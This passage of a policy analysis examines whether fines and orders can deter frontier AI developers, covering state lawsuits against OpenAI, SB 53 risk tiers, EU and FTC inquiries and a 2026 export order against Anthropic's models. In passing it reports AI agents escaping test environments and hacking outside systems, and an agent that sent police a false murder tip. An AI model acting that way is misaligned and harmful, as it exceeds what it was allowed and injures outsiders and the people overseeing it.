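At OpenAI's annualised revenue of $50 billion, $400,000 is about four minutes of sales and $5 billion is more than five weeks. The last row shows that the wording of the law sets no practical limit, but it is not a realistic outcome. It includes people worldwide, many of whom have probably never read about how OpenAI tests its models, and no judge would award more than the company is worth.

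The two halves of California's argument lead to very different penalties. If the violation is careless testing, the state would naturally count incidents, and the penalty is trivial. If the violation is deception, the state can argue for counting the people deceived or OpenAI's misleading statements. The state thus has a financial reason to stress what OpenAI said over what its agents did, although the agents are the greater danger. Unfortunately, a developer might respond to a large award for deception by saying less about its safety practices.

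The penalty would exceed the $104 million cost of a month's delay once the court counted about 21,000 violations by both defendants. That count is far higher than any plausible number of incidents but a tiny fraction of the number of OpenAI users. The New Mexico case against Meta suggests that juries will accept very large counts and that judges will then cut the award.

Even the doubling for two defendants is uncertain, because the court might find that only the company committed the violations. California says the foundation can appoint and remove the company's board and oversees its safety practices, but Rijo notes that the complaint does not separate what each did.

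OpenAI's rivals cannot yet tell from the case whether they could face a penalty of $400,000 or $5 billion. A cautious board might prepare for the larger sum, while an optimistic one might ignore the matter. California could reduce this uncertainty by saying how it intends to count violations, but it would give up the kind of bargaining advantage that the states had over Meta.

### The missing risk tiers

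The alleged breaches of SB 53 are much simpler. In May 2026 OpenAI published the safety framework that the law requires, called the Frontier Governance Framework, and said it would place each new model in one of three risk tiers for each of four dangers:

- cyberattacks
- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons
- harmful manipulation
- loss of control

OpenAI has promised to take stronger precautions for higher tiers. But it assigned no tiers when it released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, the full model in July or GPT-6 Astra in September. The Midas Project, the watchdog group behind the allegation, counts these as three violations. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, told Forlini that the law lets companies choose their own rules and requires only that they follow them.

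OpenAI says it is confident that it complied. It assessed the later models under its older Preparedness Framework, which it calls the foundation of its approach, and rated Astra "critical" for cyberattacks, the highest level in that framework. OpenAI says the newer framework explains how its existing practices meet the law's requirements. This defence is reasonable for the dangers that both frameworks cover, but weak for loss of control, which occurred in July and which the Midas Project says the older framework does not assess.

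If each missing tier were a separate violation, four dangers and three models would make 12 violations and a maximum penalty of $12 million. That is only about two hours of OpenAI's revenue, but much more than the assessments would have cost to write. Suppose the work for one model costs $200,000 and skipping it risks a $1 million fine. A company that considers only money will do the work if it thinks the chance of a fine is above 20%. OpenAI either believed it had complied or thought a fine was less likely than that. It may also have had reasons other than cost, such as not wanting to publish an awkward rating.

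California does not appear to have sought a penalty under SB 53 from OpenAI or anyone else. The November suit relies only on unfair competition and public nuisance claims. Leaving out SB 53 makes sense for the Hugging Face attack, which, as Politico reported, fell outside the law's disclosure and enforcement rules. The omission is harder to explain for the missing tiers, because anyone can look for them in the documents that OpenAI publishes with each model.

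If the state does not act on such a visible possible breach, other developers may conclude that it will not enforce the small duties. One fine could correct that impression, as with the paper mills. Bonta may have good reasons to wait, since his office's resources are small compared with OpenAI's legal budget and a case over Hugging Face matters more. He may also accept OpenAI's reading of the law.

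A penalty for missing tiers could also encourage companies to promise less, because SB 53 holds each company to its own commitments. OpenAI might respond to a fine by assigning the tiers, or it might remove them from its framework. Its rivals could write their frameworks in vaguer terms. The legislature could prevent this by specifying what an assessment must contain.

### The AI Office's first requests for information

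An investigation costs a company money even if it never leads to a penalty. Lawyers have to read the questions, engineers have to find the records, and executives have to approve the answers. If twenty people who each cost $500,000 a year spend two months on this, the company spends about $1.7 million, more than SB 53's maximum fine for one violation. The staffing figures are assumptions, because developers have not published what they spend on responding.

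The EU's AI Office first used its new powers on 24 August 2026, when it sent requests for information to AI providers, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents AI providers in the EU. His date agrees with what Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, told Euractiv that week. Some reports instead give 1 September, which is when the Commission confirmed the requests at a press briefing, according to TIC's en la Web's *Bruselas manda sus primeras cartas del AI Act* (2026). Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) reported on 1 September that dozens of companies had received requests.

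The Commission sent two sets of questions. Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that some developers of the most advanced models had to explain how they protect their models from theft by people or by other AI systems. The Commission also asked how much access they give outside evaluators, what they do with safety advice from outsiders, and how they monitor the use of a model after its release. The other set, about copyright, went to more than 30 companies that had not published the required summary of their training data or had ignored earlier, informal questions.

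In August, Virkkunen would not say who had received the security questions, but she said the Commission had left out some developers because it was already in close contact with them. In October, she told a summit in Dublin that the AI Office had asked about security, external evaluation and monitoring. Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Sends Information Requests to OpenAI and Anthropic* (2026), which relays a Euronews report, names both companies as recipients.

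It is unclear when OpenAI and Anthropic received their requests. The topics match the August list, which suggests that the two companies were in the first group. But Regnier said on 11 September that the Commission was in close contact with both, so they may have been among the developers it had left out. Euronews reported that the AI Office wrote to them after finding that the documents they had volunteered were insufficient, and Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) described Brussels as increasing the pressure in mid-October. On this reading, the two companies could have satisfied the regulator voluntarily but did not.

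A developer that does not answer gets a second request, and can be fined if it ignores that one too. The AI Office can therefore fine a developer without proving that its model was unsafe, and a failure to answer is much easier to prove than inadequate safeguards.

The copyright questions probably deter better than the security questions. A company could have avoided them by publishing its summary or answering an informal letter, so the extra work fell on companies that had not complied. The security questions may have gone to careful developers of advanced models as well as careless ones. Extra work that both have to do gives neither a reason to be careful. The questions may still reveal which developers are careless, and the AI Office could then inspect those developers.

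It is also unclear whether the AI Act covers the July attack. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) questions whether the law applies to models that escape while a developer is still testing them, and legal experts disagree. If it does not, the Commission could withdraw OpenAI's products from the market but might have no power over the experiments that led to the attack. The AI Office can at least hear about such experiments through a channel it has opened for whistleblowers, who may be the only people outside management to learn of a failed test.

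### The Federal Trade Commission

The FTC confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives.

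Anthropic, then a few weeks from listing its shares, warned that the investigation could bring significant costs and force it to change how it designs its models, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026). The warning shows that management thought the inquiry was serious enough to mention, even though the FTC usually cannot fine a first offender. It does not show that Anthropic expects to lose or has changed anything, because a company about to sell shares has good reason to mention such risks: investors may sue if it leaves one out.

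The demand for testimony may influence Anthropic more than the demand for documents. Lawyers can deal with documents, but an executive has to testify in person and under oath. That gives the executive a reason to find out beforehand what the company knew, as Zuckerberg's quarterly certificate does for him.

Investigations can take time away from safety work, as when a security engineer spends a month assembling old records for lawyers instead of improving the test environment. Companies may also become reluctant to write down concerns that an investigator could later read. Regulators can limit both problems by asking for records that a careful developer would keep anyway, such as a log of each loss of control and the company's response.

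### Suits by other states

Florida sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026, seven weeks before the Hugging Face attack. According to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026), the complaint has ten counts, names five OpenAI companies and the chief executive, Sam Altman, and asks for up to $10,000 per violation, four times California's figure. The case is about harm to ChatGPT users, especially children. It did not prevent the attack, but it gave OpenAI no reason to expect legal trouble over how it isolates test models.

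Florida wants to hold Altman personally liable, which follows Coffee's advice to pursue individuals. OpenAI might still reimburse or insure him, which would weaken the deterrent effect.

The eight states that sued on 14 October were Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. Bernard and Hendrix report that they coordinated their cases and hired the same lawyers, but each filed in its own state. Sharing the work makes it cheaper for a small state to sue a very rich company, and separate filings make it harder for OpenAI to avoid a loss. If OpenAI had a 20% chance of losing each case, and the results were independent, it would have an 83% chance of losing at least one. The true figure is probably lower because the complaints share long passages, so an argument that fails in Iowa is likely to fail in Kansas too.

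In response to the October suits, OpenAI said it had built protections for children into ChatGPT and would keep improving them. It had begun this work, like its new test safeguards, before the states sued. Lawsuits by families and Meta's $17 billion settlement had already made the risks clear.

A court order could require more specific changes. The Florida Attorney General's Office has asked the court to stop OpenAI from continuing the disputed practices in Florida and to make it remove what the state calls a dangerous public nuisance. If Florida wins, OpenAI could change ChatGPT for everyone or only for users there. It has made a local change before, when it introduced age checks in Italy.

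## Whether governments will penalise their own leading AI companies

Florida would lose little if an American AI developer fell behind a Chinese one, but the federal government would lose much more. It may therefore be unwilling to seriously hurt a national champion, a company whose success it treats as a national interest. If developers expect this leniency, even very high maximum penalties will deter them less.

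### Why developers might not believe the threat

The argument that acting against a large company would harm the country is older than AI. In March 2013 the US attorney general, Eric Holder, told senators that some banks had grown so large that they were difficult to prosecute, because a criminal charge could damage the national economy. He later denied that any bank was too big to jail. In April 2018 a journalist photographed Mark Zuckerberg's notes at a Senate hearing. If asked about breaking up Facebook, he planned to answer that this would strengthen Chinese companies.

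Frontier developers can make a stronger case than Facebook could. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 describes a "race to achieve global dominance". *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, published by the Arms Control Association, reports that the White House believed at the time that a hands-off policy was the best way to win it. The risk analysis firm RANE (2026) warns that even limits on releasing and exporting American models could hand Chinese rivals a victory. A fine large enough to stop a developer from training its next model would presumably help those rivals more.

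A crippling penalty would also hurt investors and the armed forces. In September 2026 OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of roughly $1.4 trillion (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The company has a contract to supply AI for the Defense Department's classified systems (Center for American Progress, *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*).

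Lobbying may protect the companies further. In *Political Connections and SEC Enforcement* (2014), Maria Correia found that companies with lasting political connections were less likely to face SEC enforcement and paid smaller penalties when they did. Well-connected companies may also have better lawyers, so their connections may not explain the whole difference.

These pressures make the threat of a harsh penalty less believable. Before a violation, the government gains by threatening a huge fine. Afterwards, the harm is done, and collecting the fine would weaken a company the government needs. A developer that foresees this will ignore the threat. Economists call this problem time inconsistency. The usual remedy is for the government to build a reputation for punishing violations. A government that punishes one company deters others, as the paper mill regulators did. But officials who think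 the AI race will be decided within a few years have less reason to build such a reputation.

Becker's formula can include this doubt. Let *q* be the probability that a government would actually impose a fine *F* after proving a violation, and let *p* now be only the probability that it detects and proves one:

expected penalty = *p* × *q* × *F*

Suppose *p* is 10%. If a developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the government would impose a $2 billion fine, the expected penalty is $100 million. A 1% chance of a $100 billion fine gives the same expected penalty, so in this example making the fine fifty times larger adds no deterrence.

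The argument contains three claims. The first is that governments will not penalise their own developers, so *q* is close to zero for any penalty. The second, weaker claim is that they will impose only light penalties, so *q* falls as the penalty grows. The third is that foreign governments have less reason to protect American companies but may back down if the US government threatens their exports.

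### The order against Anthropic's models

The US government acted against a leading American developer in June 2026. On 2 June Trump signed an executive order for a voluntary framework under which officials could examine advanced models for up to a month before release. The order explicitly ruled out a licensing requirement. Ten days later the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's two newest models. AP's *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (2026) called this the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to advanced AI.

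Anthropic had released one of the models, Fable 5, to the public that week. The other, Mythos 5, was more capable, and Anthropic shared it with only a few users because of its hacking ability. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the directive barred every foreign national from using either model, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company concluded that it could comply only by switching both off for everyone. According to Xinhua's *Anthropic says U.S. government lifts export controls on its powerful AI models* (2026), the government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic said it would begin restoring access the next day.

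Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026 was about $16.3 billion, or $90 million a day. If the two models would have added a tenth to that, their 18 days offline cost the company about $162 million in sales. That is more than the $138 million it can currently be fined under the AI Act, and 162 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53. The actual loss could be much smaller if customers went back to Anthropic's older models.

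This episode shows that a government can act against its own leading AI companies. Officials removed an American company's best product within days of its launch, despite the race with China. They also undercut their own programme to help American companies sell AI abroad. Dean Ball, a former AI adviser to the administration, told Axios' *AI+ Government* (2026) that the strategy behind the programme no longer seemed relevant to the people making decisions.

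However, this was a conduct order, not a penalty for breaking a rule. The government imposed it without publicly finding that Anthropic had violated anything. The order shows that officials will accept a large cost to a national champion to prevent a danger they fear, but not whether they would accept a similar cost to punish a past accident.

### Safety or a quarrel

The government's motive is disputed. According to reporting cited in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, officials had asked Anthropic to pause the release, without success. Amazon then apparently reported a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to do what its safeguards should prevent. One official said the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences. *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI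 models* (Lawrence, 2026) reports that a senior official blamed the company's "recklessness" in dealing with vulnerabilities.

Anthropic says the letter gave no details of the security concern. It says the jailbreak consisted of asking Fable to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws, and that other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find the same flaws. It also says that outside testers and the government had spent thousands of hours attacking Fable's safeguards before the launch. Anthropic had an interest in making the jailbreak sound trivial, but the government published nothing to contradict its account.

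Anthropic and the administration were also already on bad terms. The company had insisted on limits to the military use of its models, and since February the Defense Department had been trying to designate it a "supply chain risk". Transformer therefore found it hard to tell whether the order was a safety measure or an attempt to crush a company the administration disliked.

Two later events favour the safety explanation. On 26 June OpenAI limited its new GPT-5.6 models to a small group of partners at the government's request, although the administration had no comparable feud with OpenAI. And the government lifted the order against Anthropic after 18 days, roughly the period the official had predicted. If it had wanted to destroy the company, it could have kept the order in place much longer. The Center for American Progress, a think tank very critical of the administration, accepts that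 the action may have been legitimate. But if Anthropic's comparison is right, a consistent rule about hacking ability should also have covered GPT-5.5. Officials probably had real security concerns, and their anger at Anthropic's refusal probably made their response harsher.

The motive determines what other companies learn. If Anthropic lost its models because its safeguards were weak, its rivals should improve their own, but if it lost them because it refused a request, they should agree to the next one. OpenAI's behaviour fits the second lesson better. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the limited release of GPT-5.6 as "bad news", and the company said it did not want such a process to become the long-term default. On 8 July Axios reported that the government had approved a broad release.

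Two weeks after the order, OpenAI agreed to delay a model, which Anthropic had refused to do before the order. This is among the clearest signs so far that action against one frontier developer can change what another does. But the comparison covers only two companies, and OpenAI might have agreed anyway to stay on good terms with the government. The delay was also short.

A developer that wants to avoid such an order does not know what precautions to take. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), a policy analyst argues that nobody, including the administration, knows the requirements for approval. Saif Khan, a former adviser to President Biden, called the system "almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) notes that the government finished its framework in August but had not published it by mid-October.

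Uncertainty of this kind weakens deterrence in the same way as a regulator's mistakes do. Suppose that losing a model for 18 days costs a developer $162 million, and that a careless developer has a 25% chance of losing it and a careful one a 20% chance. The careless developer then expects to lose $40.5 million and the careful one $32.4 million. Although both expect large losses, the order gives a developer reason to spend only about $8 million on safety, which is the difference between the two losses.

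The government's legal position may also be weak. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argues that courts would quickly block a compulsory licensing system with no basis in statute. Anthropic complied with the June order and negotiated, but a company facing a year-long ban would have far more reason to sue. Anthropic supports giving the government power to block unsafe models if Congress writes that power into law with a fair and transparent process. Such a law would make a threat to withdraw a model more credible and harder to use against a company for political reasons.

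### The White House accord

The federal government was gentler after the Hugging Face attack. On 29 September 2026 the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Basu, the one-page document calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing".

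The accord sets no penalty for a company that ignores it, though it refers vaguely to future laws or regulations. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start". On the day of the signing, The New York Times reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. California served its subpoena on OpenAI the next day.

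In October Anthropic disclosed that one of its agents had tried to fill in visa applications and had sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. The White House then ordered frontier developers to disclose all known incidents immediately and help the organisations affected. In *Strict liability is gaining traction*, Kahn (2026) calls this the closest the administration had come to mandating anything. That overlooks the legally binding June order, but he is right that most federal requests were officially voluntary. He adds that companies understood they might face limits on their releases if they refused.

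The June order may therefore give the accord some force. On 3 December officials and company leaders set deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor still calling the accord "nonbinding". The companies must hire outside safety auditors by 31 December. Standards for internal controls and board reviews follow in January, according to Stan's *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (2026). If a company misses a deadline without consequences, its rivals will learn that they can safely ignore the accord. If all the companies comply, it will be hard to tell whether they feared the government or had planned to hire auditors anyway.

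So far the federal record supports the claim that governments act lightly against their own leading AI companies, at least over accidents. Officials withdrew a model they feared criminals or foreign spies might use, but asked companies to police themselves after the companies' AI agents attacked outsiders. The FTC's subpoenas are a partial exception, because the agency could still bring a case.

### States that sue their own companies

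The administration has also tried to stop states from regulating AI. According to the law firm DWT (2025), Trump signed an executive order in December 2025 meant to help the United States win the AI race by overriding or penalising burdensome state rules. The order directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept them. The Commerce Department had until 11 March 2026 to list the laws it considered "onerous". In *Trump Administration Issues Executive Order in Attempt to Preempt State AI Laws*, Jenner & Block expected California and Colorado to be the main targets.

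An executive order cannot repeal a state law. Only Congress or a court can override one, and Axios described Congress in June as frozen on AI before the midterm elections. Florida, California and eight other states sued OpenAI. Most of these states have Republican attorneys general, who could have been expected to follow a president of their own party. California's suit fits the national champion argument even less well, since OpenAI and Anthropic are headquartered there and employ many well-paid people who pay state taxes.

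State officials have different incentives from federal ones. If an order slows OpenAI down and China benefits, the harm is spread across the country, while an attorney general who wins gets the penalty for the state and credit with its voters. The national champion argument also has to hold for every official who can sue. If each of fifty attorneys general had only a 5% chance of suing a developer, and they decided independently, there would be a 92% chance that at least one did. In practice they copy each other, so the number is only a rough guide, but it is harder to protect a company from fifty attorneys general than from one.

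States may still impose only light penalties. California and New York both lowered the maximum penalties in their frontier AI laws, and neither appears to have used them against a developer yet. The lawsuits could lead to far larger sums, but the amounts will depend on judges and settlement talks.

Congress could still take most of this power away from the states by passing a federal law that overrides theirs, which White House advisers have been seeking. That would probably end enforcement of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act. The current lawsuits would be harder to stop, because they rely on general rules about deception and public nuisance that also apply to banks and car dealers. If Congress exempted AI companies from those rules too, it would be much more plausible that governments will not penalise their own leading AI companies.

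### Europe and the threat of tariffs

On 23 July 2026 the European Commission fined Google €890 million (about $1 billion) under the Digital Markets Act, the EU's competition law for the largest online platforms. The Commission found that Google had broken the rules on ranking search results and on "steering", which means directing customers to offers outside its app store, according to *Trump threatens EU with new tariffs in response to Google fine* (Campbell, 2026). The total was the highest for any company under that law, according to *EU fines Google US$1 billion, risking US fury* (South China Morning Post, 2026).

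Brussels knew that fining Google €890m could be expensive for the EU. New American tariffs were already expected (Euronews, *Brussels slaps €890m fine on Google despite looming new US tariffs*, 2026). The US Trade Representative said the decision created uncertainty for the EU-US trade deal (Euronews, *Google fine 'creates uncertainty' for EU-US trade deal, USTR says*, 2026). The next day Trump said Europe would pay a "very big price". He threatened "substantial" tariffs and a possible Section 301 investigation, which lets the president impose tariffs in response to unfair trade practices (Gulf News, *Trump says EU to pay 'very big price' for Google fine*, 2026).

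MediaPost's *EU Fines Google $1B, Trump Imposes New Tariffs* (2026) puts the fine and new tariffs in the same headline. The tariffs had been expected before the fine, so the headline does not show that one caused the other. That expectation does make the threat of tariffs less useful as a deterrent, because the EU gains nothing by not fining Google if the US will impose tariffs anyway.

The Commission still took up its powers over general-purpose AI models on 2 August, as planned. It sent its first requests for information three weeks later and said publicly in September that it could recall a model. Before it had those powers, it had spent months asking for access to Anthropic's Mythos, and the company agreed only in June, according to The Next Web. None of these steps cost an American company much, so the Commission has yet to show that it would fine an AI developer despite a trade threat.

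The size of the Google fine is some evidence that retaliation makes penalties smaller. The Digital Markets Act allows fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover. Google's parent company took in more than $400 billion in 2025, so the fine was about 0.25% of turnover, a fortieth of the maximum. But the Commission rarely imposes fines close to the maximum, even when nobody is threatening it. To show that the threat reduced this fine, someone would need to see earlier drafts of the decision or hear from the officials who set the amount.

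Trade threats can delay a government's decision or reverse it. In September 2025 the European Commission postponed Google's advertising fine for several days after its own trade commissioner objected, and then imposed it. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over a digital services tax that would have cost American technology companies billions of dollars, and Canada dropped the tax two days later.

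Canada sends about three-quarters of its goods exports to the United States, while the EU sends only about a fifth. The threat of American retaliation is therefore more likely to deter a small country that depends on American customers than the EU. The same probably applies to AI. A country such as Canada could investigate an American developer, but the developer would have good reason to doubt that a heavy fine would survive pressure from the US government.

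The June order also weakens the American case against European enforcement. The US government took an American model off the market at a few hours' notice, so it would find it hard to argue that the EU may never do so. But governments often defend a company abroad while reserving for themselves the right to discipline it.

### China's treatment of Alibaba and Didi

China's government has punished its own leading companies more severely than the United States has punished its own. In October 2020 Jack Ma, the founder of the online retailer Alibaba, criticised financial regulators in a speech. Within two weeks the authorities had halted what would have been the largest stock market listing in history, that of Alibaba's financial affiliate, Ant Group. In April 2021, after an investigation of less than four months, the competition regulator fined Alibaba 18.2 billion yuan ($2.8 billion) for making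 merchants sell only on its platform. The fine was 4% of the company's domestic sales in 2019.

Didi, China's dominant ride-hailing company, listed its shares in New York on 30 June 2021. Two days later the internet regulator opened a review of Didi's data security and stopped the company from registering new users. The regulator soon had Didi's app removed from app stores. In July 2022 it fined the company 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), more than 4% of its annual revenue, and fined its two top executives 1 million yuan each. By then Didi had withdrawn its shares from the New York exchange.

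The government later softened its approach. It let Didi register new users again from January 2023, a year and a half after the ban. In 2024 the competition regulator said Alibaba had completed three years of corrections with good results, and in February 2025 Jack Ma attended a meeting of business leaders with President Xi Jinping. China's economy had slowed in the meantime, and the government wanted private companies to invest.

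In these cases, as in the June order against Anthropic, the government moved quickly against a leading domestic company that seemed to defy it. Companies could learn more clearly about the risks of defiance than about the underlying rules. Alibaba's case was more than a political quarrel, because the company did have to stop a specific practice. But other Chinese companies may have concluded mainly that they should avoid criticising regulators or listing abroad against officials' wishes.

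The later reversal also matters, because a developer that expects the government to relent might wait for the pressure to pass instead of changing how it works. A government that sees a company as important to the national interest has reason to punish it when it becomes too independent, but also to relent when the economy needs it.

### Volkswagen on both sides of the Atlantic

Volkswagen is the clearest example of a home government treating a company more leniently than a foreign government did. The German carmaker installed software that reduced its diesel cars' emissions only during official tests. Researchers at West Virginia University found that the cars polluted far more on the road, and American regulators forced the company to admit the deception in 2015. German regulators had much more experience with Volkswagen but had not exposed the deception.

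| | United States | Germany |
|---|---|---|
| Year | 2017 | 2018 |
| Criminal and civil penalties | $4.3 billion | €1 billion |
| Cars covered | About 590,000 in the US | 10.7 million worldwide |
| Penalty per car | About $7,300 | About €93 |

The American penalty on Volkswagen was more than sixty times as large per car as the German one. Volkswagen also had to set aside up to $14.7 billion in the United States in 2016 to buy back cars, compensate owners and reduce pollution.

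The difference reflects the two countries' laws as well as any favouritism. German law capped the fine for the offence itself at €5 million, and the other €995 million was the profit that prosecutors calculated Volkswagen had made from it. American law allows a large civil penalty for every car, and American limits on nitrogen oxides, the pollutants involved, were also stricter. But a legislature can protect companies by keeping the maximum fine low, and Germany's carmakers have long had great political influence. German courts did eventually punish individuals, sentencing two former Volkswagen managers to prison in 2025.

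In December 2023 the American engine maker Cummins agreed to pay $1.675 billion over devices that weakened emissions controls on nearly a million pickup truck engines. It was the largest civil penalty ever under the Clean Air Act, above the roughly $1.45 billion paid by Germany's Volkswagen. Volkswagen also paid a $2.8 billion criminal penalty and Cummins did not, but Volkswagen had lied to investigators and its employees had destroyed evidence. American regulators were evidently willing to fine a domestic company heavily, though Cummins matters much less to the national economy than the frontier AI developers do.

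The EU is in a similar position with American AI developers to the one the United States was in with Volkswagen. It has a large market, tough laws and no AI company of its own on the same scale. But Trump has threatened the EU with a trade war, which Germany could not credibly have done to the United States.

### Do enforcers fine foreign companies more?

The law professor Brandon Garrett studied many American prosecutions and found, in *Globalized Corporate Prosecutions* (2011) and his book *Too Big to Jail* (2014), that foreign companies paid much larger criminal fines on average than domestic ones. The first very large banks to plead guilty after Holder's testimony were also foreign. Credit Suisse and BNP Paribas did so in 2014, and the American banks Citicorp and JPMorgan Chase followed a year later.

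The averages do not prove that prosecutors are biased, because the two groups of cases differ. Investigating a company abroad is expensive, so prosecutors may take on only the largest foreign cases. Suppose they fine every company the dollar value of the harm it caused. They prosecute three domestic companies that caused $1 million, $10 million and $100 million of harm, but only one foreign company, which caused $100 million. The average fine is $37 million for domestic companies and $100 million for foreign ones, even though the prosecutors applied the same rule to every company.

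Selection can also hide favouritism. If prosecutors drop cases against national champions, those companies never appear in the data. The domestic companies that remain are the ones nobody protected, and their fines may look normal. Comparing fines can therefore reveal little about the national champion argument, which mostly concerns cases that never begin.

European evidence is mixed too. In *Is European M&A Regulation Protectionist?* (2007), Aktas, de Bodt and Roll studied mergers from the 1990s and found that the Commission was more likely to intervene against a foreign buyer when the deal seemed likely to hurt European rivals. A larger study by Bradford, Jackson and Zytnick, *Is EU Merger Control Used for Protectionism?* (2018), covered mergers from 1990 to 2014 and found no systematic bias against foreign buyers. Almost every company planning a large merger has to notify regulators,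 so these studies avoid much of the selection problem in prosecutions. But they concern permission to merge, and regulators might behave differently when choosing whom to fine.

### Which threats developers can discount

As of 2026, the US government is willing to act against its own AI companies. Foreign regulators will not necessarily give way, at least in the EU, though those in countries that depend more on American trade may. But a government will probably not impose a penalty that threatens a leading developer's survival, and it may lose interest in a milder one once the political mood changes.

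Under this version, penalties could still deter developers considerably. A developer can reasonably ignore the threat of a $100 billion fine, but it has reason to take a short order seriously after watching a rival lose its best model for 18 days. If it puts the chance of the same treatment at 20%, the expected cost is about $32 million. A 10% chance of the maximum fine under SB 53 has an expected cost of $100,000. Short orders are also easier for a government to use against a leading domestic company, because it can lift them as soon as the company cooperates, before the company falls far behind.

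The same flexibility creates a problem, because a developer can reduce its chance of such an order either by making its models safer or by improving its relations with the White House. While officials keep their standards secret, the company can't know how much safety would be enough, and it may find lobbying a better investment than safety work. Published criteria would make safety work a more reliable way to avoid an order, though they would not make the government more willing to penalise its leading companies.

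## Whether penalties are too blunt an instrument

Even a government willing to penalise its own AI companies may end up penalising the wrong conduct or the wrong people. A penalty is too blunt if it can't change harmful conduct without also affecting other conduct or other people. Critics who call penalties blunt may mean that they punish broken rules instead of danger, that they don't fall on the people who made the decision, or that they lead companies to hide incidents, leave markets or comply only on paper. These are separate problems, and fixing one can make another worse.

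Curl and Rozenshtein apply the word "blunt" to controls on chips, cloud computing and training data, which restrict harmless and harmful uses alike. A limit on chip sales, for example, would slow a hospital's research as well as a hacker's. They count rules for developers among the measures that can be more precise, so their argument gives little support to the claim that fines are too blunt.

### Penalties for broken rules instead of danger

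Under SB 53, a developer that carefully isolates the hacking agents it tests owes a penalty if it sends in a required report a week late. A developer that tests such agents on a machine with an internet connection owes nothing, as long as it never promised to isolate them and files every document on time.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, similarly criticize rules based on how much computing power a developer used to train a model. Their main example is SB 1047, a California bill vetoed by the governor in September 2024, which would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. That month, OpenAI released o1-mini, a small model that was almost certainly below the threshold but beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics. A penalty tied to the threshold would have deterred OpenAI from crossing it, but not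 from building a more capable model in another way. Developers could also dispute what counts toward the total, such as failed training runs or the computing power used to generate training data.

Ball and Ramakrishnan conclude that the law should cover companies that spend a lot on AI research, and should take all their activities into account. They are not arguing against penalties. If a rule identifies danger poorly, a better rule makes the same fine more precise, so the charge that penalties are too blunt is mostly a criticism of how legislators write rules.

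The usual reply is that penalties need less technical knowledge from the state than design rules do. An official who writes a rule on how to isolate an AI agent has to know which methods work and revise the rule when they stop working. An official who fines a company for data theft only has to show that the company's agent took the data. The company, which knows far more about its own systems, can then choose the cheapest way to prevent a repeat.

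This reply assumes that someone can observe the harm afterwards, which is true of stolen data but not of a 1% chance of a catastrophe that doesn't occur. To penalise the risk itself, the state has to estimate it, which requires the knowledge that penalties were supposed to make unnecessary. Regulators therefore find it easiest to penalise missing paperwork, which is often the conduct least related to the danger.

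### Who pays

Coffee objected that shareholders pay the fine while the manager who broke the rule keeps his job. In *Sam Altman is Driving Drunk, Let Him Face the Consequences*, Baker (2026) applies the same reasoning to AI and wants the people who run the companies to face the risk of prosecution and jail.

Fines hurt users less than this criticism suggests. A one-off fine doesn't change a company's most profitable price, so the company has little reason to raise prices afterwards. Users lose much more when a regulator blocks a product, as Italians did during the four weeks without ChatGPT. Liability for each harmful use also affects users, because it raises the cost of serving them and so gives the company a reason to raise prices.

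A sanction that destroys a company can mostly harm people who had no part in the offense. In 2002 a jury convicted the accounting firm Arthur Andersen of obstructing justice after its staff shredded documents about their client Enron. The firm gave up auditing public companies, and most of its roughly 28,000 American employees had to find other work, though few had anything to do with Enron. The Supreme Court overturned the conviction in 2005.

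Defenders of penalties reply that a coarse sanction can still influence the people in charge. Slabe's *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* (2026) argues that a corporate conviction puts shareholders' capital and officers' careers at risk. In The Capitol Forum's *The AI Industry Wants Out of the Law* (2026), the law professor Zephyr Teachout describes how this influence could work through investors. Securities law requires a company to disclose serious risks before it sells shares. In her account, investors stay away if those risks include heavy liability, and a company that foresees this will not build the risky product.

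Teachout's argument depends on investors taking the risk seriously. Anthropic warned of the FTC's investigation in October 2026 and still listed its shares a few weeks later. That is only one case, and investors may have been right not to worry, because the FTC usually can't fine a first offender.

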